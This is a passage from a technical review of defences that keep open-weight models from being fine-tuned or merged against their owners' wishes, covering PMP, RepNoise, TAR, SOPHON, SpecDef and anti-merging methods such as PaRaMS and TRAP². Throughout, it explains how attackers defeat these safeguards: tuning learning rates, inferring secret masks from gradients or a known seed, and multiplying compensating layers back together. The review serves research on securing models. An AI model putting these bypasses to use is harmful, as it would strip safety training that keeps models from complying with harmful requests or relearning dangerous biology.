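The developer begins with random weights, runs a warm-up of 500 steps, and ranks the weights by the size of their gradients. Once the selection has stopped changing, the top 70% become the mask. The paper calls this a sparse subnetwork, although it contains most of the weights. From then on the developer trains only the weights in the mask. The other 30% keep their random starting values but still take part in every calculation. The developer then publishes all the weights and keeps the mask secret.

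The trained weights have adapted to the frozen ones, and anyone who fine-tunes the whole model moves both. For a step of size η in the direction −g, the original training loss L becomes approximately

$$L(\theta) - \eta\,\nabla L^\top g + \tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^\top H g.$$

Wang and colleagues assume that the loss is fairly flat along the trained weights and sharply curved along the frozen ones. The last term is then large and positive whenever a step moves the frozen weights. Someone with the mask can fine-tune only the others. The researchers checked the assumption by moving the weights in random directions. The loss rose steeply when they moved all the weights, but hardly at all when they moved only the ones in the mask.

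The paper also states, as a formal proposition, that a small enough step must raise the loss on average, but this doesn't follow. When η is small, the middle term outweighs the last one, because the middle term is proportional to η and the last to η². Nobody has trained the frozen weights, so their gradient is generally not zero, and moving them could lower the loss. The paper acknowledges in its proof sketch that the middle term can have either sign. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect larger steps to raise the loss, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

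The main experiment trained a 1.1-billion-weight language model with the TinyLlama design, once normally and once with PMP. The table shows accuracy on four tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, before and after someone without the mask fine-tunes the whole model.

| Task | Normal, before | PMP, before | Normal, after | PMP, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (is a review positive?) | 50.7% | 50.8% | 83.1% | 76.0% |
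| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 50.6% | 50.7% | 79.4% | 63.8% |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 36.8% | 38.7% | 86.5% | 78.2% |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 36.8% | 32.8% | 71.2% | 59.5% |

PMP makes fine-tuning less effective, but nothing collapses. On the review task, the attacker still gains 25 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues conclude from the scores before fine-tuning that PMP preserves the model's abilities. But both models scored near or below chance on these tasks, so any harm from freezing 30% of the weights would hardly show. The models were also trained on only about 164 million tokens, very little text for a network of this size. The PMP model may have fine-tuned badly partly because it was already weaker.

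Two other results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. People with the mask got results from the same released model that were at least as good as those of people without it, and clearly better on several tasks, although the paper says only that the mask can "partially mitigate" the damage. The model was also easier to fine-tune when the researchers froze a random 30% of the weights than when they chose the mask by gradients.

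The mask may also be hard to keep secret. Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker can't identify the frozen weights by their gradients, because the gradients of frozen and unfrozen weights overlap in size. But their graph leaves out gradients close to zero, which, according to the caption, belong mostly to frozen weights. An attacker could start by freezing the weights with near-zero gradients. The frozen weights also keep their original random values, so anyone who knew the initialisation code and the random seed could regenerate these values and see which weights had never changed. Wang and colleagues give their seed as 42 and consider only attackers who look at gradients. A developer could prevent this second attack by keeping the seed secret.

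### Changing the learning rate

In February 2026, Rosati and colleagues tested ten earlier defences in the paper that introduced their own method, SpecDef. They used models released by other researchers, mostly versions of a Llama model with eight billion weights, and each had been trained to remove or suppress dangerous biological knowledge. They attacked the models with ordinary fine-tuning on questions about that knowledge, at up to five learning rates. The table gives the average number of steps, with a limit of 510, before a model scored over 60% on questions held back from training.

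| Defence | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| RepNoise, which turns the model's internal signals for harmful text into noise | not reached | 30 | 33 |
| TAR, which simulates attacks during training | not reached | 66 | 66 |
| Deep Ignorance, which filters dangerous text out of the original training data | not tested | not reached | 126 |

At the lowest learning rate, seven of the nine defences tested held for all 510 steps, but at the highest, all ten failed, and none lasted more than about 130 steps on average. In a test on harmful requests, RepNoise held for 2,597 steps at the lowest rate but only 130 at a rate ten times higher. A defence can look very strong if its designers test it only at one low learning rate.

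The comparison is less fair to some of the ten methods, because their developers never claimed they would withstand further training. But other researchers have reached similar conclusions. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched for the best attack settings against 21 models, five of them with added defences. They got every model to comply with harmful requests while it kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability. They also cite a review that found papers often report resistance to thousands of training steps or more, while outside testers found that the best defences withstood several hundred.

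More recent defences still perform only slightly better than no defence. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) reports a test in which a protected model went through harmless fine-tuning and then ten epochs of attack. It scored 5.1% on the paper's measure of the forbidden capability, compared with 6.5% for an unprotected model.

Rosati and colleagues did not test SOPHON or PMP, so their results count against these methods only indirectly. The evidence against SOPHON is stronger because it relies on the same kind of simulated attack as TAR, which, according to Wang, Zhu and Wang, adapts MLAC to language models. However, SOPHON's simulations cover a wide range of learning rates. In Deng and colleagues' tests with momentum, it resisted fine-tuning for 20 epochs at 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, the two rates that suited the task. It failed against a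 different optimizer and longer fine-tuning.

Rosati and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to doubt SOPHON. Deng and colleagues want to trap the model in a local optimum, where every small change to the weights raises the restricted loss even though much better weights exist elsewhere. Rosati and colleagues cite work showing that bad local optima are rare in deep networks and very hard to find, and that adding noise to the training steps can move a model out of them. The SOPHON model's late recovery with Adam and Adadelta is consistent with this.

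PMP works differently from most of the ten defences, and its designers did not recover normal performance at any of the three learning rates they tried. However, the PMP paper reports only how far the final score falls short of a normal model's, while Rosati and colleagues count the steps an attacker needs to reach a target. An attacker whose target was 75% on the review task would have succeeded against PMP.

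## 2026: SpecDef, the same function with weights that cannot be trained

Rosati and colleagues introduced their own defence, SpecDef (short for spectral deformation), in the same paper that tested those ten defences. It needs no training or harmful examples. The owner rewrites a few weight matrices once, before release, so that the model computes the same function but ordinary fine-tuning breaks it. Rewriting ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model with about 20 billion weights, took under 15 seconds.

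Rosati and colleagues chose to raise the curvature, which an owner can do by changing singular values, after ruling out two other approaches. They consider it impractical to trap the model in a bad local optimum. They also ruled out starting the attacker far from any weights that do the harmful task well, because a pretrained model is already close to good weights for most tasks.

### Stretching a matrix and undoing it

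Any weight matrix W equals a product UΣVᵀ, in which U and V only rotate or reflect and the diagonal of Σ holds the singular values. SpecDef multiplies the largest few singular values by a number α. If $\tilde\Sigma$ is the result, the stretched matrix and the layer that compensates for it are

$$\tilde W = U\tilde\Sigma V^\top, \qquad C = U\,\Sigma\,\tilde\Sigma^{-1}U^\top.$$

The network applies $\tilde W$ and then $C$, with no activation function between them. $C$ shrinks exactly the directions that $\tilde W$ stretched, so $C\tilde W = W$ and the output matches the original network's for every input.

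Take the 2×2 identity matrix, which leaves its input alone, and stretch the direction (1, 1) by α = 10,000:

$$\tilde W = \begin{bmatrix} 5000.5 & 4999.5 \\ 4999.5 & 5000.5 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{bmatrix} 0.50005 & -0.49995 \\ -0.49995 & 0.50005 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The first matrix turns the input (1, 0) into (5000.5, 4999.5). For each output, the second matrix takes slightly more than half of one number and subtracts slightly less than half of the other, which gives (1, 0) again. Raising the first matrix's top-left entry, 5000.5, by 1% changes the final output for the same input to about (26, −25).

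Independent 1% noise on all eight entries would put each output off by about 50, while the same noise on the identity matrix causes an error of about 0.01. So this rewriting is sensitive to relative noise, unlike the neuron rescaling of Dinh and colleagues. Stretching along (1, 1) mixes the neurons, so the correct output depends on large terms that nearly cancel, much as in MimosaNet. Stretching along (1, 0) would only rescale one neuron, and relative noise would do no extra harm. The sensitivity to noise is an inference from the algebra, since Rosati and colleagues were interested in fine-tuning and report no tests with noise.

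They also state that some networks don't need the extra layer. If the activation function lets positive constants pass through, as ReLU does, they would put the compensation into a neighbouring layer on the other side of the activation. This doesn't generally work, as the example shows. For the input (1, −1), applying ReLU between $\tilde W$ and C gives about (0.5, −0.5), while ReLU alone gives (1, 0). ReLU lets a positive constant through for each neuron, but not a matrix that mixes neurons. Their experiments on language models insert the extra layer, which avoids the problem.

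### From singular values to learning rates

A product of single numbers shows why stretching raises the curvature. Let y = d·c·a·w·x, where a is the weight to be stretched. SpecDef multiplies a by α and divides c by α, which leaves y unchanged. Differentiating y with respect to both c and w removes them from the product, leaving d·a·x. This second derivative grows by a factor of α because it contains a but not c.

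The same thing happens with matrices. The part of the Hessian that belongs to C and the layer before the stretched matrix has the form $P\tilde W Q$, where P and Q depend on the data, the other weights and the slopes of the activation functions. The largest singular value of the whole Hessian is at least as large as that of any part. Rosati and colleagues prove that

$$\sigma_1(H) \ge \sigma_{r_1}(P)\,\sigma_1(\tilde W)\,\sigma_{r_2}(Q)\,\cos\theta_1\cos\theta_2.$$

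Here σ₁ is the largest singular value, and r₁ and r₂ set how many directions of P and Q to count. The two cosines measure how closely the directions of the three matrices line up. If neither cosine is zero and the other factors stay fixed, the lower bound on the curvature rises in proportion to the largest singular value of $\tilde W$. Stretching several directions makes good alignment more likely. The main experiments stretch 25 in each matrix.

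The paper's formal proof that SpecDef raises the curvature uses the wrong part of the Hessian. It uses the second derivative with respect to the layers on either side of the pair, which are w and d in the chain. That derivative is c·a·x, and SpecDef leaves c·a unchanged. The conclusion still holds because the argument works for w and c. But the curvature rises only when training changes the stretched matrix or its partner, because the pair still acts as the original matrix for the rest of the weights.

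The numerical check uses the right layers. In small three-layer networks, raising the singular value from 1 to 5,000 increased the largest curvature of the output from an average of 1.5 to about 3,500. In a small attention layer, it rose from 2.5 to about 7,600.

As with the cancelling pair, high curvature forces small steps, because gradient descent diverges at learning rates above about 2/L, where L is the largest curvature. The same learning rate applies in every direction, so progress along the flat ones is slow.

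Suppose an attacker trains the example layer to give new outputs for two inputs, (1, 1) and (1, −1), with half the squared error as the loss. For the identity matrix, the curvature is 2 for both inputs, and one step at a learning rate of 0.5 corrects both outputs. After SpecDef, the first input reaches the compensating layer as (10,000, 10,000). The curvature is then about 200 million, so the learning rate has to stay below 10⁻⁸ for training to be stable. At half that limit, one step corrects the first output. But the second input reaches the layer unstretched, as (1, −1), and halving its error takes about 70 million steps at that rate, or about 35 million near the limit.

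Rosati and colleagues express the slowdown with standard results from optimization. If the starting weights are a distance D from a point where the loss is level, the number of steps that guarantees a gradient no larger than ε is

$$k = \frac{(LD)^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Raising L by a factor of 10,000 raises this number 100-million-fold. For Nesterov's accelerated method, which has the best possible guarantee among methods that use only gradients, the number of steps grows with the square root of L, so it would rise about 100-fold. These formulas give a number of steps that is always enough under their assumptions, but some attackers may need fewer.

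The damage is again smaller with AdamW than with plain gradient descent. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, AdamW's first step would move the output for (1, 1) by about 0.2 in the stretched example and 0.00002 in the original. The damage therefore grows in proportion to α, rather than α squared as with plain gradient descent.

An owner can choose α by finding the lowest learning rate at which the model still learns. Rosati and colleagues estimate this rate at about 10⁻⁶ for many language models and suggest starting with its reciprocal, an α of one million. A much smaller α was enough in several of their tests.

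### Fine-tuning a stretched language model

The main tests stretched five randomly chosen matrices in versions of Llama-3.1-8B. This barely changed the model's ordinary abilities. Even with α at a billion, no score moved by more than one percentage point on four standard benchmarks and a test of dangerous biology knowledge.

This result must depend on how precisely the computer stores the weights. If α were a billion, the entries of the 2×2 example would be 500,000,000.5 and 499,999,999.5. The common 32-bit format rounds both to 500,000,000, so the layer would give the same output for (1, 0) and (0, 1).

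Rosati and colleagues then tried to fine-tune the models with AdamW, using three random seeds at each of five learning rates. They repeated the biology attack they had used on the earlier defences in one test, and trained the models to comply with harmful requests in the other. A run ended when the attacker's score passed 60% or when the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, had doubled. They call this doubling divergence and count it as a success for the defence.

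| α | Relearning biology | Complying with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unmodified) | Attack succeeded in 26 to 120 steps on average | Attack succeeded in 40 to 293 steps on average |
| 1,000 | All runs diverged at four of the five rates | Some runs diverged at every rate, but not all |
| 10,000 | All runs diverged at every rate | All runs diverged at the highest rate only |
| 1,000,000 | All runs diverged at every rate | All runs diverged at every rate |

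GPT-OSS-20B gave similar results. The attacker used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The unmodified model complied with harmful requests after 193 to 580 training steps, depending on the learning rate. With α = 10,000, every run diverged at all three learning rates.

The researchers stopped most of the diverged runs after ten steps, probably at the first check, so these tests don't show whether more training would have repaired the model. An attacker would have good reason to continue. Rosati and colleagues expect that continuing would only make the model worse, but their evidence for this comes from much smaller networks.

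The Llama and GPT-OSS-20B tests also don't include learning rates below 10⁻⁶. At such rates, the unmodified Llama models learned too slowly to reach the biology target within 510 steps. A stretched model might reach it, because its outputs move further with each step. The team's experiments on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, suggest that the omission matters. An earlier method had erased Van Gogh's style from the generator, and the attacker tried to restore it with LoRA. The table shows how much less the resulting images resembled Van Gogh-style reference images than images from an attacked model without SpecDef did. A value of zero or less means SpecDef gave no protection.

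| Attacker's learning rate | α = 10,000 | α = 100,000 | α = 1 million | α = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 44% | 44% | 77% | 77% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 33% | 40% | 77% | 77% |
| 10⁻⁶ | −8% | 34% | 50% | 77% |
| 10⁻⁷ | −9% | −2% | 39% | 77% |

With α = 10,000, the attacker could restore the style by lowering the learning rate to 10⁻⁶. With α = 100,000, the rate had to be lowered to 10⁻⁷, and with α = 1,000,000 neither rate worked. So a moderate α lowers the range of usable learning rates, and only a very large one pushes it below every rate the attacker tried. Some of the protected generators ended up producing only black images.

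### When a small stretch helps the attacker

A stretch that is too weak can speed up fine-tuning, because it makes the gradients larger while the steps are still small enough to be stable. At the lowest learning rate, RepNoise alone resisted harmful fine-tuning for 2,597 steps. When Rosati and colleagues added SpecDef with α = 1,000, the attack succeeded after 40 steps on average and no run diverged. At α = 100,000, every run diverged.

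They used this to test the older methods. Seven defended models had each kept an attacker below the 60% target for 510 steps. After a stretch of only α = 10, the attack reached the target on six of them in fewer than 200 steps on average. On the seventh, TAR, at least one run diverged.

This helps to explain how those defences had been working. Rosati and colleagues think they made the loss unusually flat in the directions that harmful fine-tuning needs, so that ordinary training steps achieved little. A slight increase in curvature would undo that. The defences had not slowed training by making the loss sharply curved, because the defended models' weight matrices had singular values much like those of the original Llama model, none above about 15. Rosati and colleagues consider flatness the explanation most consistent with their results, but have not proved it.

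### Optimizers that allow for curvature

An attacker might try an optimizer built for sharply curved losses. Sophia and AdaHessian estimate each weight's curvature and take smaller steps where it is high. Muon keeps the directions of each matrix update but makes the update equally large in all of them. Rosati and colleagues ran the biology test with all three optimizers, at three learning rates each.

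| Optimizer | Unmodified model | α = 1,000 | α = 10,000 | α = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | Reached the target only at the highest rate, in 316 steps | Reached it at the highest rate in 140 steps | All runs diverged at two of three rates | All runs diverged |
| Sophia | Reached it at the two lower rates, in 36 and 60 steps | All runs diverged | not reported | not reported |
| AdaHessian | Reached it in 60 to 126 steps | All runs diverged at two of three rates | All runs diverged | not reported |

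Muon performed best, but none of the optimizers could train the model once α was large enough. Rosati and colleagues found a likely reason in a network small enough for them to compute the full Hessian. Most of the new curvature was in the off-diagonal entries, which describe how pairs of weights act together, and an optimizer that treats each weight separately doesn't account for it. The chain of numbers also has this kind of curvature, because y is a straight-line function of each weight alone and curves only when two of them change.

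The small network had to separate two intertwined spirals of points. The researchers retuned six optimizers after applying SpecDef and trained the network with each for 1,000 epochs. Before SpecDef, the best optimizer reached 84% accuracy. Afterwards, none exceeded 65%, where guessing would give 50%. This is the best evidence that longer training and careful tuning do not let an attacker overcome SpecDef, although two of the six optimizers, including Newton's method, had done little better than 65% before it was applied.

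Newton's method uses the full Hessian, so high curvature alone should not slow it down. Its speed depends on how quickly the curvature changes from point to point. Rosati and colleagues argue that stretching a matrix often increases this rate of change too, but concede that their lower bound on the increase can be zero or negative, in which case it does not guarantee any increase.

### What the limit theorems prove

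Rosati and colleagues also set out to show that no defence of this kind can stop a determined attacker. Their argument has two parts. Theorem 7 concerns which parts of a network an owner can use to raise the curvature without limit. It assumes

- a feed-forward network, in which each layer passes its outputs to the next;
- inputs no larger than some fixed size;
- activation functions that do not magnify differences between their inputs, and whose first and second derivatives are similarly limited.

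Under these assumptions, the owner can raise the curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices. The inputs and activation functions can contribute at most a fixed amount. The researchers argue that the result extends to the attention and normalization layers of modern language models, because those layers also have a limited effect once the weights are fixed.

Theorem 8 concerns the cost of reversing such a change. If the largest singular value in a network of n layers is M, an attacker can bring every layer's largest singular value down to

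$$M^{1/k}$$

by adding at most (k − 1)n linear layers, without changing the function. A singular value of 10,000 falls to 100 if the attacker doubles the number of layers, and to 10 with four times as many. The cost is linear in k, while the owner's α enters only through its logarithm. Multiplying α by ten costs the owner nothing extra, but it adds only a fixed amount to the attacker's bill.

Rosati and colleagues conclude from the two theorems that an informed attacker can always make the model trainable again with effort proportional to the model's size. The theorems don't quite establish this, because Theorem 8 guarantees smaller singular values, while training depends on the curvature. In the 2×2 example, replacing the stretched matrix with several gentler ones would leave the numbers reaching the compensating layer as large as before, so the curvature there would not fall. The claim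 that training recovers therefore depends on experiments.

Those experiments support the conclusion. For a Llama model with one stretched layer, the attacker had to add one layer to restore training at α = 100,000, two at a million, and three at a billion. In each case the attacker reached the target within 130 steps.

A harder test stretched every eligible layer of SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million weights. The compensating layers increased the model to 876 million weights. The table gives the further increase the attacker needed.

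| α | Size needed to restore training, relative to the protected model |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 4 times |
| 1 million | about 6 times |
| 10 million | about 10 times |

The paper assigns its one absolute figure, 4.99 billion weights, to the last row, but the figure probably belongs to the middle row because it is only 5.7 times 876 million. At that size, a training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. A company or a government could easily afford this for a small model. For a model with hundreds of billions of weights, a sixfold increase would be a serious expense, though perhaps far less than the cost of training a comparable model from scratch.

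### Accidents and adversaries

These requirements apply to a general attack, which works however the owner raised the singular values. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can defeat SpecDef much more easily by combining the compensated layers. In the example, multiplying C by $\tilde W$ gives back the identity matrix, which removes both the protection and the extra weights. The pair is also easy to spot, because it consists of two consecutive linear layers, one with huge entries. The researchers did not try to hide it, because their theorems had convinced them that hiding it would not make the model secure.

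SpecDef would therefore do little against the kind of thief MimosaNet was meant to stop. A thief able to recognise the pair could recover an ordinary model, then fine-tune it or add noise as usual.

Rosati and colleagues recommend SpecDef only for safety, where nobody is trying to defeat the protection, and not for security, where somebody is. Fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests even when the user doesn't intend it, and the user may not notice. With SpecDef, the user would see the model break within a few training steps. A developer might also use SpecDef to show that it had taken precautions, and so reduce its liability. The researchers say that even a high training cost would not protect against a state trying to develop weapons.

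A weak lock may still have legal value. Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, in the 2025 workshop paper *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, compared an earlier version of the method to digital rights management, the software that restricts copying of films and e-books. People often break such software, but doing so is illegal in many countries. If similar laws covered models, a lock that took deliberate effort to remove could help show that whoever removed it did so intentionally.

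SpecDef also blocks legitimate fine-tuning, because it raises the curvature regardless of the new data. Rosati and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest that later versions might link specific singular values to specific kinds of data. *Secret Coordinates*, by Choi, explores function-preserving changes that depend on a secret key, so that the key holder could still edit the model. So far, Choi has proved an advantage for the key holder in only one case, a single kind of edit to a two-layer linear network.

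In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026), Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues instead train the locked model to imitate the original, so it preserves the function only approximately. With enough of this training, a locked version of a Qwen3 model with 600 million weights predicted Wikipedia text as well as the original.

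## 2025 and 2026: models that fail when merged, and how the protection was undone

SpecDef and the other defences against fine-tuning assume an attacker who trains the model, but merging needs little or no training. Someone downloads several models that other people have fine-tuned, adds up their weights, and gets one model with some of each one's abilities. Hugging Face already held nearly 30,000 merged models when Wei, Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *Disrupting Model Merging*, proposed what they call the first method for preventing merging. It was meant to protect a company that publishes a fine-tuned model under a licence from a free-rider who ignores the licence and merges the model into their own.

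### Why fine-tuned models can be added together

The basic method is task arithmetic. Several people start from the same public base model, with weights θ₀, and fine-tune it for different tasks. If the weights for task i end up at θᵢ, the difference from the base is the task vector τᵢ. Merging adds the task vectors to the base at some strength s:

$$\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0, \qquad \theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + s\sum_i \tau_i.$$

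Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.52 after fine-tuning on traffic signs and 0.49 after fine-tuning on cars. With s = 0.8, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.8 × (0.02 − 0.01) = 0.508. With two models and s = 1/2, task arithmetic averages their weights. Some newer methods drop small or conflicting entries from the task vectors but still add up what remains.

Merging works because the models were fine-tuned from the same base. Fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the models usually stay in the same low-loss basin. Each neuron also keeps roughly the same role in all of them, so it makes sense to add its weights across models. Merging still lowers accuracy. In tests reported in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), eight image classifiers averaged 88.8% on their own tasks before merging and 67.2% afterwards.

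### Moving a model away from its relatives

Wei and colleagues' method, PaRaMS, moves a model out of the shared basin without changing its outputs. It applies to transformers, which alternate between attention layers and small feed-forward networks. In each feed-forward network, the owner shuffles the neurons with a permutation matrix P:

$$W_2P^\top\,\phi(PW_1x + Pb_1) + b_2 = W_2\,\phi(W_1x + b_1) + b_2.$$

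The owner picks the shuffle that puts the weights as far as possible from the base model's.

A two-neuron network shows the effect on merging. It computes relu(x) − relu(−x), which equals x, using incoming weights of 1 and −1 and outgoing weights of 1 and −1. Swapping the neurons gives another network that computes x. But averaging the weights of the two networks makes all four weights zero, so the merged network outputs 0 for every input.

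In the attention layers, as in Kim's experiments, a head depends on its query and key matrices only through their product. The same is true of its value and output matrices, which pass on what the head has read. The owner can therefore insert an invertible matrix into each pair and cancel it, whatever the input X:

$$(XW_QA)(XW_KA^{-\top})^\top = (XW_Q)(XW_K)^\top, \qquad (XW_VB)(B^{-1}W_O) = XW_VW_O.$$

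In PaRaMS, A and B are diagonal, so they only rescale. *Model Unmerging* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced MergeLock, which leaves the feed-forward networks unchanged and uses much more general matrices, each the product of a random matrix, a permutation and a diagonal scaling. The owner can give these matrices to authorised users as a key for restoring the original weights, so that they can merge the model as usual.

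The general matrices do more damage. Suppose a query weight and a key weight are both 1, and the owner rescales them to c and 1/c. Averaging the two versions gives a product of

$$\frac{1+c}{2}\cdot\frac{1+1/c}{2},$$

which is at most 1.125 if c lies between 0.5 and 1.5. If the owner instead changes both signs, which also preserves the product, the average is zero. A general matrix can change signs and mix the dimensions of a head, and positive scaling can't.

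A cancels out between the query and key matrices only if nothing comes between them. Before comparing queries and keys, Llama and Qwen language models rotate them by an angle that depends on each token's position. Most choices of A would not cancel after that rotation, so the owner of such a model has to choose A more carefully.

Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on ViT-B/32, the image-reading part of the CLIP model. They protected a version that recognises 397 kinds of scene and merged it with seven other models, one at a time. The table gives the average accuracy over both tasks in each merge and the average distance of the query and key weights from the base model's.

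| Protection | Distance from the base model | Accuracy after merging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 78.1% |
| PaRaMS | 20.1 | 5.9% |
| MergeLock | 270.3 | 3.8% |

Wei and colleagues found similar damage in other kinds of models. A Llama 2 model that classified the emotion in a text scored 97.6% after an ordinary merge and 21.4% after a merge with PaRaMS applied. When they merged only small added matrices, which they could rescale but not shuffle, the score fell less, from 96.1% to 52.7%. Merged image generators produced little but noise.

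According to Guo and colleagues, MergeBarrier inserts rotations into the attention layers and replaces the activation functions in the feed-forward networks with approximations. The protected model's outputs are therefore close to the original's but not identical.

### Training a model not to merge

Two other methods train the model instead of rewriting it afterwards. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2025) introduced MergeGuard in *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection*. The owner first fine-tunes the model with a penalty on large weights, which is meant to spread what the model learns over many weights. The owner then identifies the most important layers, leaves them unchanged, and subtracts the task vector from selected influential weights in the other layers. Chen and colleagues call the multiplier for this subtraction small but set it to 1, so the step returns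 those weights to their base values.

MergeGuard lowered the average accuracy of eight larger classifiers (ViT-L/14) from 94.1% to 92.4%. After merging, accuracy averaged 40.3%, compared with 84.5% without protection. Chen and colleagues also report that PaRaMS barely worked on the same architecture, with merged models averaging 63%. But Guo and colleagues report 6%, and Wei and colleagues' tests agree with the lower figure.

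TRAP², introduced by Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape*, is the most direct attempt to train fragility into a model. Merging usually changes the strength of each model's update. Averaging four models, for example, applies each update at a quarter of its normal strength. TRAP² therefore trains an update that works only at full strength.

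Let W₀ be the base model's weights, ΔW the update and L the loss on the owner's task. TRAP² minimises

$$J(\Delta W) = L(W_0 + \Delta W) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[w(s)\,L(W_0 + s\,\Delta W)\big].$$

The first term keeps the model accurate at s = 1, and the second rewards a high loss at other strengths. At each training step, the method draws a random s between 0.05 and 2, skipping 0.95 to 1.05, and computes both losses on the same examples. The factor w(s) is 1/s in the image experiments, because the gradients would otherwise be weak when s is small. Jang and colleagues choose the balance λ separately for each dataset, using 0.01 or 0.001 for the adapters in the main tests.

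A classifier's standard loss has no upper limit, so rewarding a high loss can make training unstable, as Deng and colleagues found with SOPHON. Jang and colleagues prove that their training converges, but they assume that J has a lower limit, which the second term doesn't guarantee. Their small λ seems to have avoided the problem in practice.

They also prove a bound on the damage from weakening the update. If the loss has a curvature of at least μ at every strength from s to 1, and a slope of size at most ε at full strength, then

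$$L(W_0 + s\,\Delta W) - L(W_0 + \Delta W) \ge \frac{\mu}{2}(1-s)^2 - \varepsilon(1-s).$$

With μ = 8 and ε = 0, halving the update would raise the loss by at least 1. The theorem doesn't show that TRAP² produces such curvature, so this has to be tested experimentally. When Jang and colleagues halved single TRAP² updates without merging them, accuracy collapsed on all eight of their image tasks, while it stayed fairly high with ordinary updates.

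### Why TRAP² suits adapters released alone

Many developers publish only an adapter, the small set of added matrices that LoRA trains, and expect users to combine it with the public base model. PaRaMS and MergeLock don't suit this arrangement because they have to rewrite the base weights too. Write $Q_0$ and $K_0$ for the base model's query and key matrices, and $\Delta_Q$ and $\Delta_K$ for the adapter's changes to them. If the owner transforms only the adapter, the product of queries and keys depends on

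$$(Q_0 + \Delta_Q A)(K_0 + \Delta_K A^{-\top})^\top = Q_0K_0^\top + Q_0A^{-1}\Delta_K^\top + \Delta_Q A K_0^\top + \Delta_Q\Delta_K^\top.$$

A cancels only in the last term. The two middle terms still contain it, so the model's answers change.

Jang and colleagues tried both methods on adapters for ViT-B/32. MergeLock reduced standalone accuracy to 6.3%, close to chance. PaRaMS, with its milder rescaling, kept it at 87.6%, but the adapter then merged as easily as an unprotected one. They also tried transforming the full weights and fitting a new adapter to the result. Standalone accuracy was then 4.2% with MergeLock and 84.4% with PaRaMS, which again did not prevent merging.

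TRAP² trains the adapter itself and never changes the base model. Its adapters averaged 88.13% on the eight tasks, compared with 88.12% for unprotected ones. It also works on networks without attention heads, such as the convolutional network ConvNeXt, where standalone accuracy was 90.7% with TRAP² and 90.6% without.

In the merging tests, Jang and colleagues protected one model and merged it with seven unprotected ones. The table shows the average accuracy over all eight tasks after task arithmetic.

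| Models merged | Base model, no fine-tuning | Merge without protection | Merge with one TRAP² model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 adapters | 42.5% | 48.3% | 23.1% |
| ViT-L/14 adapters | 60.6% | 62.9% | 33.6% |
| ConvNeXt adapters | 54.6% | 49.2% | 14.7% |
| ViT-B/32, all weights fine-tuned | 42.5% | 50.0% | 28.5% |

The free-rider could choose the merging strength that worked best on a validation set. Jang and colleagues also tried 12 more elaborate ways of merging the ViT-B/32 adapters. With a TRAP² adapter in the merge, none of these methods averaged more than 41.6%, so the free-rider usually ended up with a model worse than the free base model. Some individual merges beat the base model, including one that scored 45.4% when the house-number adapter was protected.

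However, the unprotected adapters also merged badly. Their accuracy fell from 88.1% alone to 48.3% when merged, and even the best merging method reached only 55.0%, so there was little accuracy left for TRAP² to remove. The ViT-L/14 adapters are a better test because one method reached 74.6% when merging them without protection. The same method reached 39.4% when the merge included a TRAP² adapter.

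The protection also worked on Llama-3.1-8B in merges of two adapters for school mathematics. One problem was to work out how much a woman earns by selling her spare eggs. Each adapter trained on that kind of problem gave the right answer alone, with or without TRAP², and so did a merge of two unprotected adapters. When either adapter in the merge was protected, the model repeated number signs or fragments of words.

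Each training step takes 1.72 times as long with TRAP² as with ordinary training. But TRAP² often needs fewer steps, and it reached the same accuracy sooner on five of the eight image tasks. The worst case was car recognition, where it took 3.7 times as long.

### Distance and fragility

A model can fail to merge without being sensitive to small edits. PaRaMS shuffles a network's neurons, which only changes their order, so noise does exactly as much harm as before. It also rescales the attention heads, but this doesn't change the harm done by noise proportional to the weights. A thief can therefore still disguise a PaRaMS model by adding noise, or adapt it by fine-tuning. Merging fails because the model's weights are now far from those of other models fine-tuned from the same base. Its task vector includes the whole effect of the shuffle, so adding it to the base model changes the weights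 drastically.

| Design | Standalone model | Why merging fails | Sensitivity to small edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaRaMS | Same outputs | The weights are far from those of related models | No greater for relative noise |
| MergeLock | Same outputs | The weights are even further away | Possibly greater, but untested |
| MergeBarrier | Nearly the same outputs | The attention weights are far away and the feed-forward networks differ | Untested |
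| MergeGuard | Slightly less accurate | The retrained and reset weights interfere with the other models | Untested |
| TRAP² | About as accurate | The update fails when its strength changes | High when the strength changes by more than about 5%, untested for noise |

MergeLock may add some fragility by accident. Its random matrices mix the dimensions of a head. If they stretch some directions much more than others, the model should become sensitive to relative noise, as it does with SpecDef.

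Of the five, TRAP² is closest to a fragile-by-design model, but it breaks mostly when an edit moves its weights directly towards or away from the base model's. Its training doesn't penalise good performance after random noise or further fine-tuning, so it probably gives little protection against a thief who wants to disguise a copy.

### How the base model reveals the secret

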